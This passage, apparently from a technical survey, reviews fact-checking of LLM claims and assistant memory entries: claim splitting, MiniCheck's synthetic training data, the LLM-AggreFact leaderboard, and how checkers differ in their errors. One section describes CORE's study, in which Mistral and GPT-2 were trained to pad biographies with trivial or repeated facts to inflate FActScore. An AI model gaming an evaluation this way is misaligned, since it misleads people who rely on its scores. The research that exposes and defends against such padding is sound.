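| Simple rewrite | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| Rewrite with the prompt from SAFE, another fact-checking method | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

All three rewrites score higher than the atomic facts. The simple rewrite has the highest overall accuracy, but about 84% of the claims are supported, so accepting every claim would score about 84%. Molecular facts have the highest balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, at 60.2% against 59.0%. With molecular facts, the checker caught only about six more of the roughly 116 unsupported claims, and it missed most of them in every version.

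Adding too much context also causes some errors. In another experiment, a rewrite turned "The album was released in 2018" into a claim that also called the album a compilation. Gunjal and Durrett had GPT-4 write articles that supported the original fact but omitted the added detail, then looked for verdicts that changed to "unsupported". After reviewing these cases by hand, they estimated that needless additions caused the change in 9.6% of claims with the simple rewrite and 1.7% with SAFE's prompt.

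### Does splitting improve the verdicts?

Many developers split text into short claims because they expect a checker to judge those more accurately. *MiniCheck* (2024), by Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett, tests this on a benchmark of about 13,000 claims from ten datasets. It compares the balanced accuracy of GPT-4 and small trained checkers, including three that it introduces. Most claims contain two to four facts. When a claim is split, it counts as supported only if the document supports every fact in it.

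| Checker | Whole claims | Split claims | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 75.6 | +0.3 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 73.3 | −1.4 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.7 | 73.2 | +0.5 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 72.6 | 72.7 | +0.1 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 71.5 | +1.1 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 69.1 | +1.2 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 64.6 | −1.9 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1 | 58.8 | −3.3 |

Splitting claims into atomic facts multiplies the cost by two to four, depending on the dataset. With GPT-4, it raised the cost of running the whole benchmark from $107 to $212 and improved the score by 0.3 points. Tang and colleagues advise against splitting until it brings a clear benefit.

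Rewriting claims to stand alone didn't help on this benchmark either. GPT-4 rewrote claims in seven of the datasets, changing between 11% and 57% of the claims in each. GPT-4's accuracy as a checker stayed the same, and MiniCheck-FT5's fell by 0.6 points. This is consistent with the results for namesakes, because here the checker already has the right document, which usually makes clear who "she" is, whereas Gunjal and Durrett's checker had to choose among several people. Tang and colleagues still expect rewriting to matter when a system must first search for the document.

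Balanced accuracy can stay nearly the same even when splitting claims into facts changes many verdicts. Suppose a checker correctly judges 95% of supported facts and 80% of unsupported ones, and its errors are independent. A supported claim with three facts passes only if all three pass, so it passes 0.95³ = 86% of the time. If one of the three facts is unsupported, the claim passes 0.20 × 0.95² = 18% of the time and is correctly rejected the other 82%. If the same checker correctly judges 92% of supported claims and 75% of unsupported ones when it checks them whole, splitting raises its balanced accuracy only from 83.5% to 83.8%. But with splitting, it rejects 14% of supported claims instead of 8%, and accepts 18% of unsupported ones instead of 25%.

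More sound claims are wrongly rejected as the number of facts grows. If the checker accepts each supported fact 95% of the time, a fully supported passage with 17 facts would pass only 42% of the time. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared splitting methods on passages of several sentences, using the same 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model as the checker and the same strict rule. The last method in the table is the paper's own, a Llama model trained to split text in a way that suits the checker.

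| Splitting method | Facts, ChatGPT passages | Balanced accuracy | Facts, PerplexityAI passages | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 17.6 | 61.6 | 16.7 | 71.4 |
| VeriScore's prompt | 5.8 | 73.7 | 4.2 | 71.0 |
| Trained splitter | 4.3 | 81.6 | 3.9 | 73.3 |

ChatGPT's passages score 20 points lower with the method that produces the most facts than with the one that produces the fewest. The differences are small for PerplexityAI's passages, so the number of facts can't be the whole explanation.

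Splitting too little causes the opposite error: the checker accepts unsupported answers. Magomere and colleagues also tested a method that split long Microsoft Copilot answers into an average of only 1.7 claims. It correctly classified 94% of the supported answers but just 8% of the unsupported ones. With their own splitter, which produced about 31 facts per answer, the figures were 61% and 50%. The two systems also used different checkers, so splitting may not account for the whole difference. But an unsupported answer usually contains many supported claims and a few unsupported ones, and a checker that judges them together can accept the answer on partial evidence.

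*CREDENCE* (2026) describes the same problem within single claims, where strong evidence for two parts can outweigh evidence against the third. Splitting the claim solves this only if the rule for combining the verdicts on its parts is strict. The paper mentions two rules, a majority vote and one in which a single refuted part refutes the whole claim. Under a majority vote, a claim with two sound parts out of three would still pass.

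### Why the tests disagree

The choice of atomic facts changes the score partly because checkers differ in the size of claim they handle best. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) merged human-checked atomic facts into claims with 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts and measured each checker's confidence, the gap between its probabilities for "True" and "False". With retrieved passages, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts, Inst-LLaMA about pairs, and a small T5 model trained for this task about groups of four.

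Lu and colleagues then trained a model to keep splitting a claim as long as this made the checker more confident. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on average for PerplexityAI's claims of two or four facts, but often fell for ChatGPT's claims. With retrieved passages, the new method was 65% accurate on ChatGPT's four-fact claims, compared with 84% for FActScore's prompt, even though the new method made the checker more confident. A developer therefore needs some human labels to test a claim size, rather than choosing it by confidence alone.

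According to Lu and colleagues, *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Qisheng Hu, Quanyu Long and Wenya Wang, 2024) found that splitting claims helps weak checkers more than strong ones, because it gives them simpler claims to check. The results in *MiniCheck* fit this only partly. AlignScore and SummaC-ZS gained more from splitting than GPT-4, but SummaC-CV, the weakest of the eight checkers, lost the most.

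Work on numerical claims shows that the benefit of splitting claims can disappear as checkers improve. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting improved the F1 score by 31.6%, despite some errors from splitting too far or too little. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a model that reasoned through each claim did worse with sub-questions, because some of them concerned side issues and drew its reasoning away from the claim. When the model sampled several lines of reasoning, they already covered the claim's different aspects, so splitting had little to add.

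Finally, splitting a claim may help mainly by improving the search for evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compares giving each part of a claim its own evidence with giving every part the evidence for the whole claim. On the PHEMEPlus dataset, F1 rose by about 6 points with separate evidence and hardly changed with shared evidence. On MMM-Fact, splitting with shared evidence lowered F1 by almost 7 points. The benchmark in *MiniCheck* supplies the document in advance, which may be why splitting helped so little there.

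For agent memory, these results support checking a one-sentence entry whole if the relevant conversation fits in the prompt. Splitting is more likely to help with a long summary, especially if its evidence is scattered over months of messages and the system has to search for each part separately.

### Raising the score with trivial facts

A text can also score well because it contains very little information. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect FActScore by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, an old model that knows few facts about most people, to exploit this. One version of each model wrote obvious statements, such as that a person exists or has a name, and another restated the same easy fact in different words.

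To prevent this, they add a selection step, CORE, between splitting and checking. It uses an entailment model to compare every pair of facts. If one entails the other, CORE may keep only one of them. Each fact also gets a weight,

w = −log P(fact | trivial statements),

where the trivial statements come from a list such as "X is a person" and "X breathes". A fact that is 99% likely given such statements has a weight of 0.01, while one that is 5% likely has a weight of 3. CORE then selects the set of facts with the highest total weight in which no fact entails another. It also requires a minimum share of the selected facts to follow from the sentences they came from, and it drops facts that the trivial statements entail.

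| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without CORE, GPT-2's trivial biographies score 28 points higher than Mistral's normal ones. CORE reverses this and lowers the normal biographies' score by only 4.4 points. Ordinary splitting prompts create some of the same padding even when nobody is trying to inflate the score. When Magomere and colleagues had three people rate splits, FActScore's prompt scored close to zero for avoiding overlap between facts, and its output included facts such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

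### Near-duplicates in a memory store

A memory store can accumulate repeated facts if the system doesn't recognize that it already has them. Suppose Dana mentions her job often, and the assistant stores "Dana is a nurse" in six different wordings. Together with her other four entries, that makes nine supported entries out of ten. The score is 90%, up from 80% without the repeats, although the store contains no new information. If the system had stored the unsupported Lyon entry six times instead, the score would be 40%. A raw score partly measures which topics Dana talks about most. Selecting facts as CORE does would give 80% in both cases.

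CORE would normally keep "Dana has worked in Lille since 2019" and drop "Dana works in Lille", because the first entails the second. If only the year is wrong, dropping the second entry lowers the score for the pair from 50% to zero. Testing every pair for entailment in both directions also takes 999,000 comparisons for a store of 1,000 entries. Comparing each entry only with its ten nearest neighbors, as Mem0 does when it adds a fact, would reduce this to about 10,000, or 20,000 with both directions.

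The system should also identify which person each entry refers to before it removes duplicates. If Dana's colleague Marc and her brother-in-law Marc are both allergic to peanuts, the store may contain "Marc is allergic to peanuts" twice, once for each man. An entailment model would treat the second entry as a copy. If the system deletes it and later links the remaining entry to her brother-in-law, it will have lost her colleague's allergy.

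## MiniCheck: a small model trained to check facts against documents

Checking text with a large model gets expensive because every claim needs its own check, sometimes against several documents. A FActScore biography has 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each fact with five passages one at a time takes 130 to 205 checks. *MiniCheck* offers a cheaper method. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 once to write training examples, then trained a small model on them to do the checking. Their best version has 770 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and runs on a single graphics card. In 2024, it was nearly as accurate as GPT-4.

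### From a score to a verdict

The checker M takes a document D and a claim c, usually one sentence, and returns a score between 0 and 1. If there are several documents, only the highest score matters:

c is supported if max M(D_j, c) > 0.5, taken over all documents D_j.

A claim passes if any one document supports it, so the rule can miss claims that need evidence from several documents. Suppose Dana says in January that she works at Saint-Luc hospital, and in March that Saint-Luc is in Lille. If each session is a separate document, neither supports "Dana works in Lille", although the two together do. Tang and colleagues suggest joining the documents in such cases, though they didn't need to for the datasets they studied.

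The rule can also accept entries it should reject. An outdated entry passes as long as one old session supports it. Each extra document also adds a chance of error. If the checker wrongly accepts an unsupported claim 2% of the time per session, and its errors are independent, the claim has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% chance of passing when checked against 50 sessions. A memory system should therefore select a few relevant sessions before running the checker.

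### Hiding each fact in two sentences

Older entailment datasets don't resemble the errors that LLMs make, and paying people to label real errors is expensive. Tang and colleagues therefore created their own examples in two ways. The first, *claim-to-document*, starts from about 400 claims in Wikipedia:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it together but not separately.
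3. GPT-4 writes a news-style paragraph that includes all these sentences without stating what follows from them. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another paragraph from the same list with one sentence left out. One fact has now probably lost its support, and so has the claim.
5. GPT-3.5 merges every possible subset of the facts into a smaller claim. A document from step 4 supports a smaller claim only if that claim leaves out the damaged fact.

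One of the original claims is that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. The supporting document says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and that a renovation doubled its capacity, so the figure of 3,000 has to be calculated. A version of the document that omits the renovation still supports the number of people staying there, but not the capacity.

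Leaving out a sentence often doesn't remove the support, because the other facts supply the same information. GPT-4 therefore checked whether the documents from step 4 still supported the claim, and the researchers discarded the 53% that did. GPT-4 read only the remaining sentence and the other facts, since it makes fewer mistakes with a short text than with a whole document.

The same method works for an entry about Dana. Take the claim "Dana is a nurse who is moving to Lyon in May", which contains two facts. These four sentences support it:

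- Everyone on the Ward 6 night rota is a nurse.
- Dana is on the Ward 6 night rota.
- Dana will move to Lyon in May if the job comes through.
- The job came through on Tuesday.

| Document | Whole claim | Dana is a nurse | Dana is moving to Lyon in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without "The job came through on Tuesday" | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
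| Without "Dana is on the Ward 6 night rota" | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |

To get all nine labels right, a model has to combine sentences to check each part of the claim. It can't learn the labels by matching words, because the second document still mentions Dana, Lyon, May and a move and differs from the first by one short sentence, yet the label for the whole claim changes. It also can't judge by the document alone, because the same document supports one part of the claim but not another. The second row also has the same error as Dana's stored entry, which turned a conditional plan into a settled one.

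### Deleting sentences from real articles

GPT-4's paragraphs differ from the documents a checker will be used on, so the second method, *document-to-claim*, starts from about 300 real news articles of roughly 500 words each. The researchers cut each article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarized each chunk in a sentence of at most 15 words. GPT-3.5 split that sentence into facts and merged them into smaller claims, as in the first method. The researchers then made copies of each chunk, deleting a different sentence from each copy, and GPT-4 checked every fact against every copy. A copy supports a claim only if it supports every fact in the claim.

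For example, one summary sentence gives the possible cost of film delays as $500 million. In its document chunk, the estimated losses are perhaps $400 million from three big films and $100 million or more from several smaller ones, so a reader has to add two figures from different sentences to check the total.

GPT-4 also compared each summary sentence with the other two chunks of the same article. The first chunk of the film article gives a range of $400 million to $600 million, so it also supports the sentence, but the third chunk doesn't. All three chunks are about the same strike and its effect on cinemas, so a model can't infer the label from the topic.

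Each method produced about 7,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool earlier entailment models, and trained Google's Flan-T5-Large on the mixture to produce MiniCheck-FT5. They trained on the document-to-claim examples last, which worked better than training on everything at once, perhaps because it readapted the model to human writing.

The 14,000 synthetic examples account for most of the model's skill. Trained on all the data, the model has a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on the researchers' benchmark. This drops to 72.7% without the claim-to-document examples, 71.5% without the document-to-claim examples and 59.9% without either. Careful construction of the examples also matters. When the researchers took a shortcut and had GPT-4 insert errors directly into the summary sentences, a model trained on the resulting examples did worse than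 chance on new claim-to-document examples.

The labels are far from perfect. Three of the researchers labeled 80 examples without seeing the existing labels, then settled their disagreements. The existing labels matched their final verdicts for 80% of the claim-to-document examples and 78% of the others. Many of the mismatches are debatable, since the researchers' individual labels matched the final verdicts only 85% to 88% of the time on average.

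### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

To test their models, Tang and colleagues combined ten existing datasets into *LLM-AggreFact*, the benchmark of about 13,000 claims on which they also tested splitting claims. People had labeled whether a document supported each claim. Most of the claims come from text written by language models, such as summaries of news, interviews and city council meetings, and answers to search queries. One dataset pairs claims from Wikipedia with the web pages they cite.

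The benchmark leaves out datasets whose makers inserted errors on purpose, because these differ from the errors models make. It also leaves out FActScore's biographies, because the annotators may have checked a fact against a different article from the one a checker would receive. A claim with partial support counts as unsupported. The average document has about 100 words in some datasets and more than 1,800 in another, and the share of unsupported claims ranges from 10% to 77%.

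The overall score is the average of the ten balanced accuracies, so a dataset with 358 claims counts as much as one with 3,702. Each checker has to use the same threshold on all ten datasets. MiniCheck-FT5 would gain only 0.4 points from a separate threshold for each dataset, whereas SummaC-CV, an older checker, would gain 9.2. This difference matters to a developer who has no labeled memory entries for tuning a threshold.

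| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not public | prompt only | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not public | prompt only | 74.1 | $165 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 355 million | AlignScore's plus 14,000 | 72.7 | $0.20 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4 | $0.20 |
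| GPT-3.5 | not public | prompt only | 69.6 | $4.75 |
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0 | $7.39 |

AlignScore was the best earlier checker of this kind. MiniCheck-RBTA is AlignScore trained further on the 14,000 synthetic examples. These amount to less than 0.3% of AlignScore's original training data, but they raised its score by 2.3 points. T5-NLI-Mixed, the largest trained checker in the table, has the lowest score.

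MiniCheck-FT5 costs about 1/450 as much as GPT-4. Checking 1,000 memory entries against 20 sessions each would cost about $165 with GPT-4 and 37 cents with MiniCheck-FT5. The lower figure assumes a graphics card rented at $0.80 an hour and kept busy the whole time. A developer who rents the card all day to check a few dozen entries will lose most of the saving.

MiniCheck-FT5 and GPT-4 have similar average scores but differ widely on some datasets. GPT-4 leads by 8.2 points on the Wikipedia claims, and MiniCheck-FT5 leads by 7.0 on answers from AI search engines. The interviews and council meetings most resemble an assistant's conversations. MiniCheck-FT5 scores 73.6 on the interviews, compared with 71.4 for GPT-4, and 77.3 on the council meetings, compared with 79.9 for GPT-4.

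LLM judges can also cost less if they check several sentences per call. When GPT-4 judged all the sentences in a summary of an interview or meeting in one call, its score changed by less than a point on either dataset, and the total cost for both fell from $16.70 to $6.72. A memory system that writes several entries from one session could save money by checking them together.

### The 7-billion-parameter version

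Later in 2024, Bespoke Labs released Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a version of InternLM 2.5 trained on 14,000 ANLI examples and 21,000 synthetic ones. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, wrote the synthetic examples. The new checker can read a long document whole, while MiniCheck-FT5 has to split it into chunks of about 500 words. Bespoke Labs reports in *Bespoke MiniCheck* that each check takes about 200 milliseconds on a modern graphics card.

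LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* announced the 7B model and the benchmark's public leaderboard, which the model topped with a score of 77.4, ahead of much larger models. It also added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, so the 77.4 is an average over eleven datasets, while MiniCheck-FT5's 74.7 covers ten. *HalluGuard* (2025), which introduces a rival checker, lists the 7B model's score on each dataset. The model's average on the original ten is 76.8, so its gain over MiniCheck-FT5 on the same datasets is 2.1 points. About half of this gain comes from the Wikipedia claims, where the score rose from 72.2 to 83.0. On one set of news summaries, the score fell from 69.9 to 65.5.

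### The leaderboard in late 2026

Several newer systems now score slightly higher than the 7B model. The top five are all *decision models*, which choose among fixed answers and return a probability for each without writing any text. Unlike MiniCheck, they are general-purpose and can answer many kinds of closed question. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives the standings as of 15 November 2026, along with the result of its own system, which combines the verdicts of three commercial models. The table adds the 7B model for comparison.

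| System | Parameters | Average of 11 datasets | Interviews | Council meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | three models | 79.5 | 74.7 | 80.4 |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 27 billion | 79.5 | 73.3 | 82.4 |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 27 billion | 79.0 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 27 billion | 78.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | not given | 78.7 | 74.5 | 83.7 |
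| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | not given | 78.5 | 74.4 | 79.9 |
| nimble-v4 (Bespoke Labs) | 9 billion | 77.8 | 72.5 | 79.7 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4 | 76.0 | 78.3 |

The best average has risen by 2.1 points in more than two years, and the model from 2024 still has the highest score in the table on the interviews. The order of the top systems means little, because the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5 to 80.5. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, ranks first only because of one set of news summaries with just 57 unsupported claims. Without that dataset, nimble-v4-max would lead 80.6 to 79.8.

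*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) also reports a higher score than the 7B MiniCheck, using a much smaller model. The model has 1 billion parameters and was trained to write a short line of reasoning before its verdict. It scores 78.1, and a variant with extra training on science and arithmetic scores 79.2. The same model trained to give only the verdict scores 57.5. The comparison with MiniCheck favors ThinknCheck, because ThinknCheck's training examples came from the benchmark's own development set, which has the same sources and labeling habits as the test set. The original MiniCheck models were not trained on any of these datasets, so their test is closer to the situation of a developer who needs to check a new kind of text.

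Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose LLMs, score about the same as the decision models:

- Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave 495 claims from the development set to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and to Jev. Astra scored 73.8 and Jev 73.3. More reasoning raised Astra's score only to 74.1.
- Hobbs and Hinson tested a frontier model that they don't name on 2,992 claims from the test set. It scored 79.6, and their own system scored 80.0 on the same claims.
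- Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, Perplexity's decision model and Jev all scored between 82.5 and 82.7.

Astra's score of 73.8 isn't enough evidence to rank it below the MiniCheck models. Jev scores 78.7 on the full test set but 73.3 on these 495 claims, so the sample was probably harder, and with so few claims the margin of error is about five points either way. Astra is much more clearly the more expensive model, at $8.93 per thousand claims compared with 5 cents for Jev. For the 1,000 entries and 20 sessions above, that comes to $179 with Astra and 96 cents with Jev.

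A general model can be the better choice if its prompt includes worked examples. The leaderboard's prompt for LLMs has an instruction but no examples. When Seo and colleagues added nine, 11 of the 12 LLMs they tested improved, and OpenAI's o1 scored highest, ahead of the 7B MiniCheck. Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong or debatable labels in the benchmark. On ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 scored 59.2 in 2024, and no system in the table above scores higher than 61.

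### Other kinds of text

A good average on LLM-AggreFact doesn't guarantee good results on other data. *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups that runs on their own computers, still uses the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck, because using an outside judge would mean sending private questions and answers off-site. The same reason applies to an assistant's memory. MuninAI's developers first tested the checker on 120 responses from RAGTruth. They measured how well its scores separated good responses from bad ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.950 for question answering, but only 0.708 and 0.723 for the other two kinds of task.

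The 7B model also does poorly on some kinds of claims. On claims about scientific papers, Rao and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 50.0, which is chance level. They also turned school math problems into claims that require a calculation, half of them true, and the model judged 51.3% correctly. Memory entries often require small calculations too. For example, if Dana says in 2026 that she came to Lille in 2019, a system may store "Dana has lived in Lille for seven years".

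Retraining MiniCheck on a particular kind of text can make it more accurate on that text. *FISCAL* (2025) describes a 7B MiniCheck retrained on synthetic claims about finance. Its accuracy on claims of the same type rose from 71.7% to 86.7%. The gains were smaller on two outside collections of financial claims, from 69.2% to 75.6% and from 58.6% to 62.6%, but these are a better guide to what retraining achieves. A developer could also retrain MiniCheck on conversations and memory entries, using sentence pairs like the ones about Dana's move. The original training documents are news articles and news-style paragraphs, which seldom contain people talking loosely about their own plans.

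### What the limits mean for memory entries

Tang and colleagues name several limits of their models, and three of them affect memory.

MiniCheck gives no reason for its verdicts. If it rejects "Dana is moving to Lyon in May", the system can't tell whether the city, the month or the certainty is wrong, so it can delete the entry but not correct it. Tang and colleagues suggest splitting the claim and checking each part. To save money, a system could do this only for rejected entries. Splitting may not help if the document says only that Dana might move, because "Dana is moving to Lyon" and "Dana's move is in May" would both fail for leaving out "might". A checker that writes out its reasoning, such as ThinknCheck, could identify the missing word, but a developer would still have to test whether its explanations are right.

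The models were trained only on English. Flan-T5 has seen other languages, but the researchers had no suitable labeled data to test the checker on them. If a user speaks French to an assistant that stores its notes in English, the checker has to compare an English claim with a French conversation, and neither the training examples nor the benchmark contains such pairs.

The third limit is that the benchmark doesn't test claims whose evidence is far apart or in different documents. This is the most serious of the three for memory, because people reveal facts about themselves a little at a time. A short entry such as "Dana works in Lille" can depend on two remarks made months apart. MiniCheck-FT5 will miss the connection unless both remarks end up in the same 500-word chunk, even if the system joins the sessions into one document. The 7B model can process both at once but may not combine them.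 Seo and colleagues found that it did much worse than o1 on two datasets whose claims require several steps of reasoning. Training a small checker on synthetic examples of such claims improved its results on both datasets without worsening them on the others.

A system can avoid part of this problem if, when it writes an entry, it stores the date and place of every remark the entry relies on. Later, it can give the checker one short document containing only those remarks. MiniCheck's training examples have the same form, a short text in which two sentences together support one fact.

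## Checkers with equal accuracy that make different errors

The leaderboard ranks checkers by average balanced accuracy, and the best ones are only a point or two apart. Godbole and Jia tested whether the choice of checker still matters, using five checkers: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, and the smaller MiniCheck-FT5 and MiniCheck-RBTA. They used the development set of LLM-AggreFact and treated RAGTruth as four datasets, which made 14 in total.

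The 7B MiniCheck averaged 77.4 and GPT-4-turbo averaged 76.2. Counting RAGTruth's four parts separately puts GPT-4-turbo ahead, 76.9 to 76.7, so the two are effectively tied.

### Which claims the checkers flag

A checker *flags* a claim when it calls the claim unsupported. For each dataset, Godbole and Jia counted the claims that both top checkers flagged and divided by the number that at least one flagged. This overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. Developers often read flagged claims to learn what kinds of mistakes a system makes, and these two checkers would give them quite different lists.

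Two equally accurate checkers can flag mostly different claims. Suppose each accepts 95% of supported claims and flags 60% of unsupported ones, and they judge 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. Each flags 60 unsupported claims and 45 supported ones. If their errors are independent, both flag about 38 of the same claims, which is 22% of the 172 that at least one flags. If half the claims were unsupported, this overlap would be 39%. Real checkers overlap more because some claims are hard for all of them. But Godbole and Jia also found the lowest consistency on datasets where under a quarter of the claims are unsupported, and a developer would hope for a similarly low share in a memory store.

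Two newer checkers, Jev and GPT-6 Astra, also disagree. They scored almost the same on the 495 claims that Do Rosario and Atef gave them, but their verdicts differed on 15.2% of the claims. Of the 198 unsupported claims, both models accepted 24, Jev alone accepted another 22, and Astra alone accepted 4. In total, Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%. Keeping only the claims that both models accept would help little compared with using Astra alone, because it would reject 4 more unsupported claims but also 12 more supported ones.

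### Strict and lenient checkers

Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's true positive and true negative rates, so a high rate on one can offset a low rate on the other. On ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. The 7B MiniCheck accepted 53% of the supported claims and rejected 67% of the unsupported ones. Their balanced accuracies were 60.8 and 60.0.

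Neither checker is consistently stricter. GPT-4-turbo's true negative rate ranged from 29% on one set of news summaries to 86% on a set of fact-checked ChatGPT answers, and the 7B MiniCheck's ranged from 31% to 91% on the same two datasets. A developer can't assume that a checker's published strictness will hold for memory entries.

The three models that Hobbs and Hinson combine in their system show the same pattern. On a sample of 2,992 claims, one of the two decision models accepted 89.5% of supported claims and rejected 67.8% of unsupported ones, while the frontier model accepted 79.7% and rejected 79.5%. Their balanced accuracies differ by less than a point. The frontier model is safer for a memory system that books travel or reminds people about allergies, because it would accept about a third fewer unsupported entries.

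Much of this difference comes from the cutoff each checker uses to count a claim as supported. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same answers from AI systems that summarize research papers, and the reported share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They also tested the checkers on 208 scientific claims with human labels. AttrScore, a small model, accepted 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones, while GPT-4o accepted 46% and rejected 92%. But when the researchers compared the scores behind the verdicts, the two models were about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Changing the cutoff would make either model stricter or more lenient.

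### Misjudging whole systems

Godbole and Jia next compared the error rate each checker reports for a text-writing system with the rate in the human labels. The table gives the results for the interviews. Its three accuracy columns cover summaries by all six systems in that dataset, and its last two columns cover one of those systems.

| Checker | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy | Claims reported as unsupported | Summaries reported as unsupported |
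|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | | | | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.3% | 40.7% | 68.5% | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.3% | 42.4% | 66.3% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| 7B MiniCheck | 91.6% | 52.5% | 72.1% | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 81.7% | 55.1% | 68.4% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 74.9% | 62.7% | 68.8% | 31.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RBTA differ by 0.3 points in balanced accuracy, but GPT-4-turbo's estimate of the error rate for claims is a third of the true rate, while MiniCheck-RBTA's is more than one and a half times the true rate.

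The same checker can also overestimate the share of unsupported claims on one dataset and underestimate it on another. For one system on ExpertQA, people marked 22.1% of the claims as unsupported, while the 7B MiniCheck marked 74.8%. For GPT-3 on another question-answering dataset, people marked 78.9% and the checker marked 69.1%.

As with the FActScore estimators, this can happen even if a checker's two rates never change. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the point at which the error changes direction. A checker with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.6 reports the correct figure only when 20% of the claims are unsupported. It makes systems with fewer unsupported claims look worse than they are, and systems with more look better.

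### Why errors grow from claims to responses

In the table, GPT-4-turbo's estimate is 12.9 points too low for claims and 29.8 points too low for summaries. The gap more than doubles because a summary counts as supported only if every claim in it is supported. Suppose each summary has three claims and each claim is unsupported with probability e, independently of the others. The share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim is then

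1 − (1 − e)³.

This gives 47% with the true rate of 19.2%, and 18% with GPT-4-turbo's 6.3%. The 13-point gap per claim becomes a 29-point gap per summary, very close to what Godbole and Jia measured.

When unsupported claims are rare, the gap grows almost in proportion to the number of claims in the response. It shrinks again when nearly every response contains an error. For example, every answer the small model Alpaca wrote without documents contained at least one unsupported claim. GPT-4-turbo's estimate for these answers was 7.5 points too low per claim but only 4 points too low per answer.

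A checker can also judge a whole response correctly while making two mistakes about its claims. If it misses the one unsupported claim in a summary and wrongly flags a different one, it still correctly labels the summary as unsupported. A memory system that deletes only the flagged claim would then remove a supported claim and keep the unsupported one.

### Comparing two systems

Developers often care less about the exact error rate than about which of two systems is better. For each pair of systems, Godbole and Jia tested whether the human labels showed a statistically significant difference, then ran the same test on the checker's verdicts. They counted a pair as wrong if only one of the two tests found a difference, or if the tests favored different systems. Across eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong and the 7B MiniCheck got 20% wrong. Neither checker reversed a significant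 difference, so every error was either a difference it missed or one that the human labels didn't show.

On the interviews, human labels gave all six systems error rates between 18.6% and 20.4%, and no pair differed significantly. GPT-4-turbo reported 6.3% for one system and 11% to 13% for the other five, so it found five differences that the human labels did not show. On news articles, people found errors in 9.6% of one Llama model's claims and 13.5% of a Mistral model's, but the 7B MiniCheck nearly erased this difference by reporting 15.7% and 16.2%.

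If a checker had the same true positive and true negative rates for every system, it would understate real differences between systems but create false ones only by chance. Collot and colleagues' case for balanced accuracy explicitly assumes that these rates are the same across systems, but this assumption can fail badly. Two of the GPT-4-based systems on ExpertQA had true error rates of 22.1% and 20.3%. With GPT-4-turbo as the checker, the estimates were 52.8% for one and 9.8% for the other.

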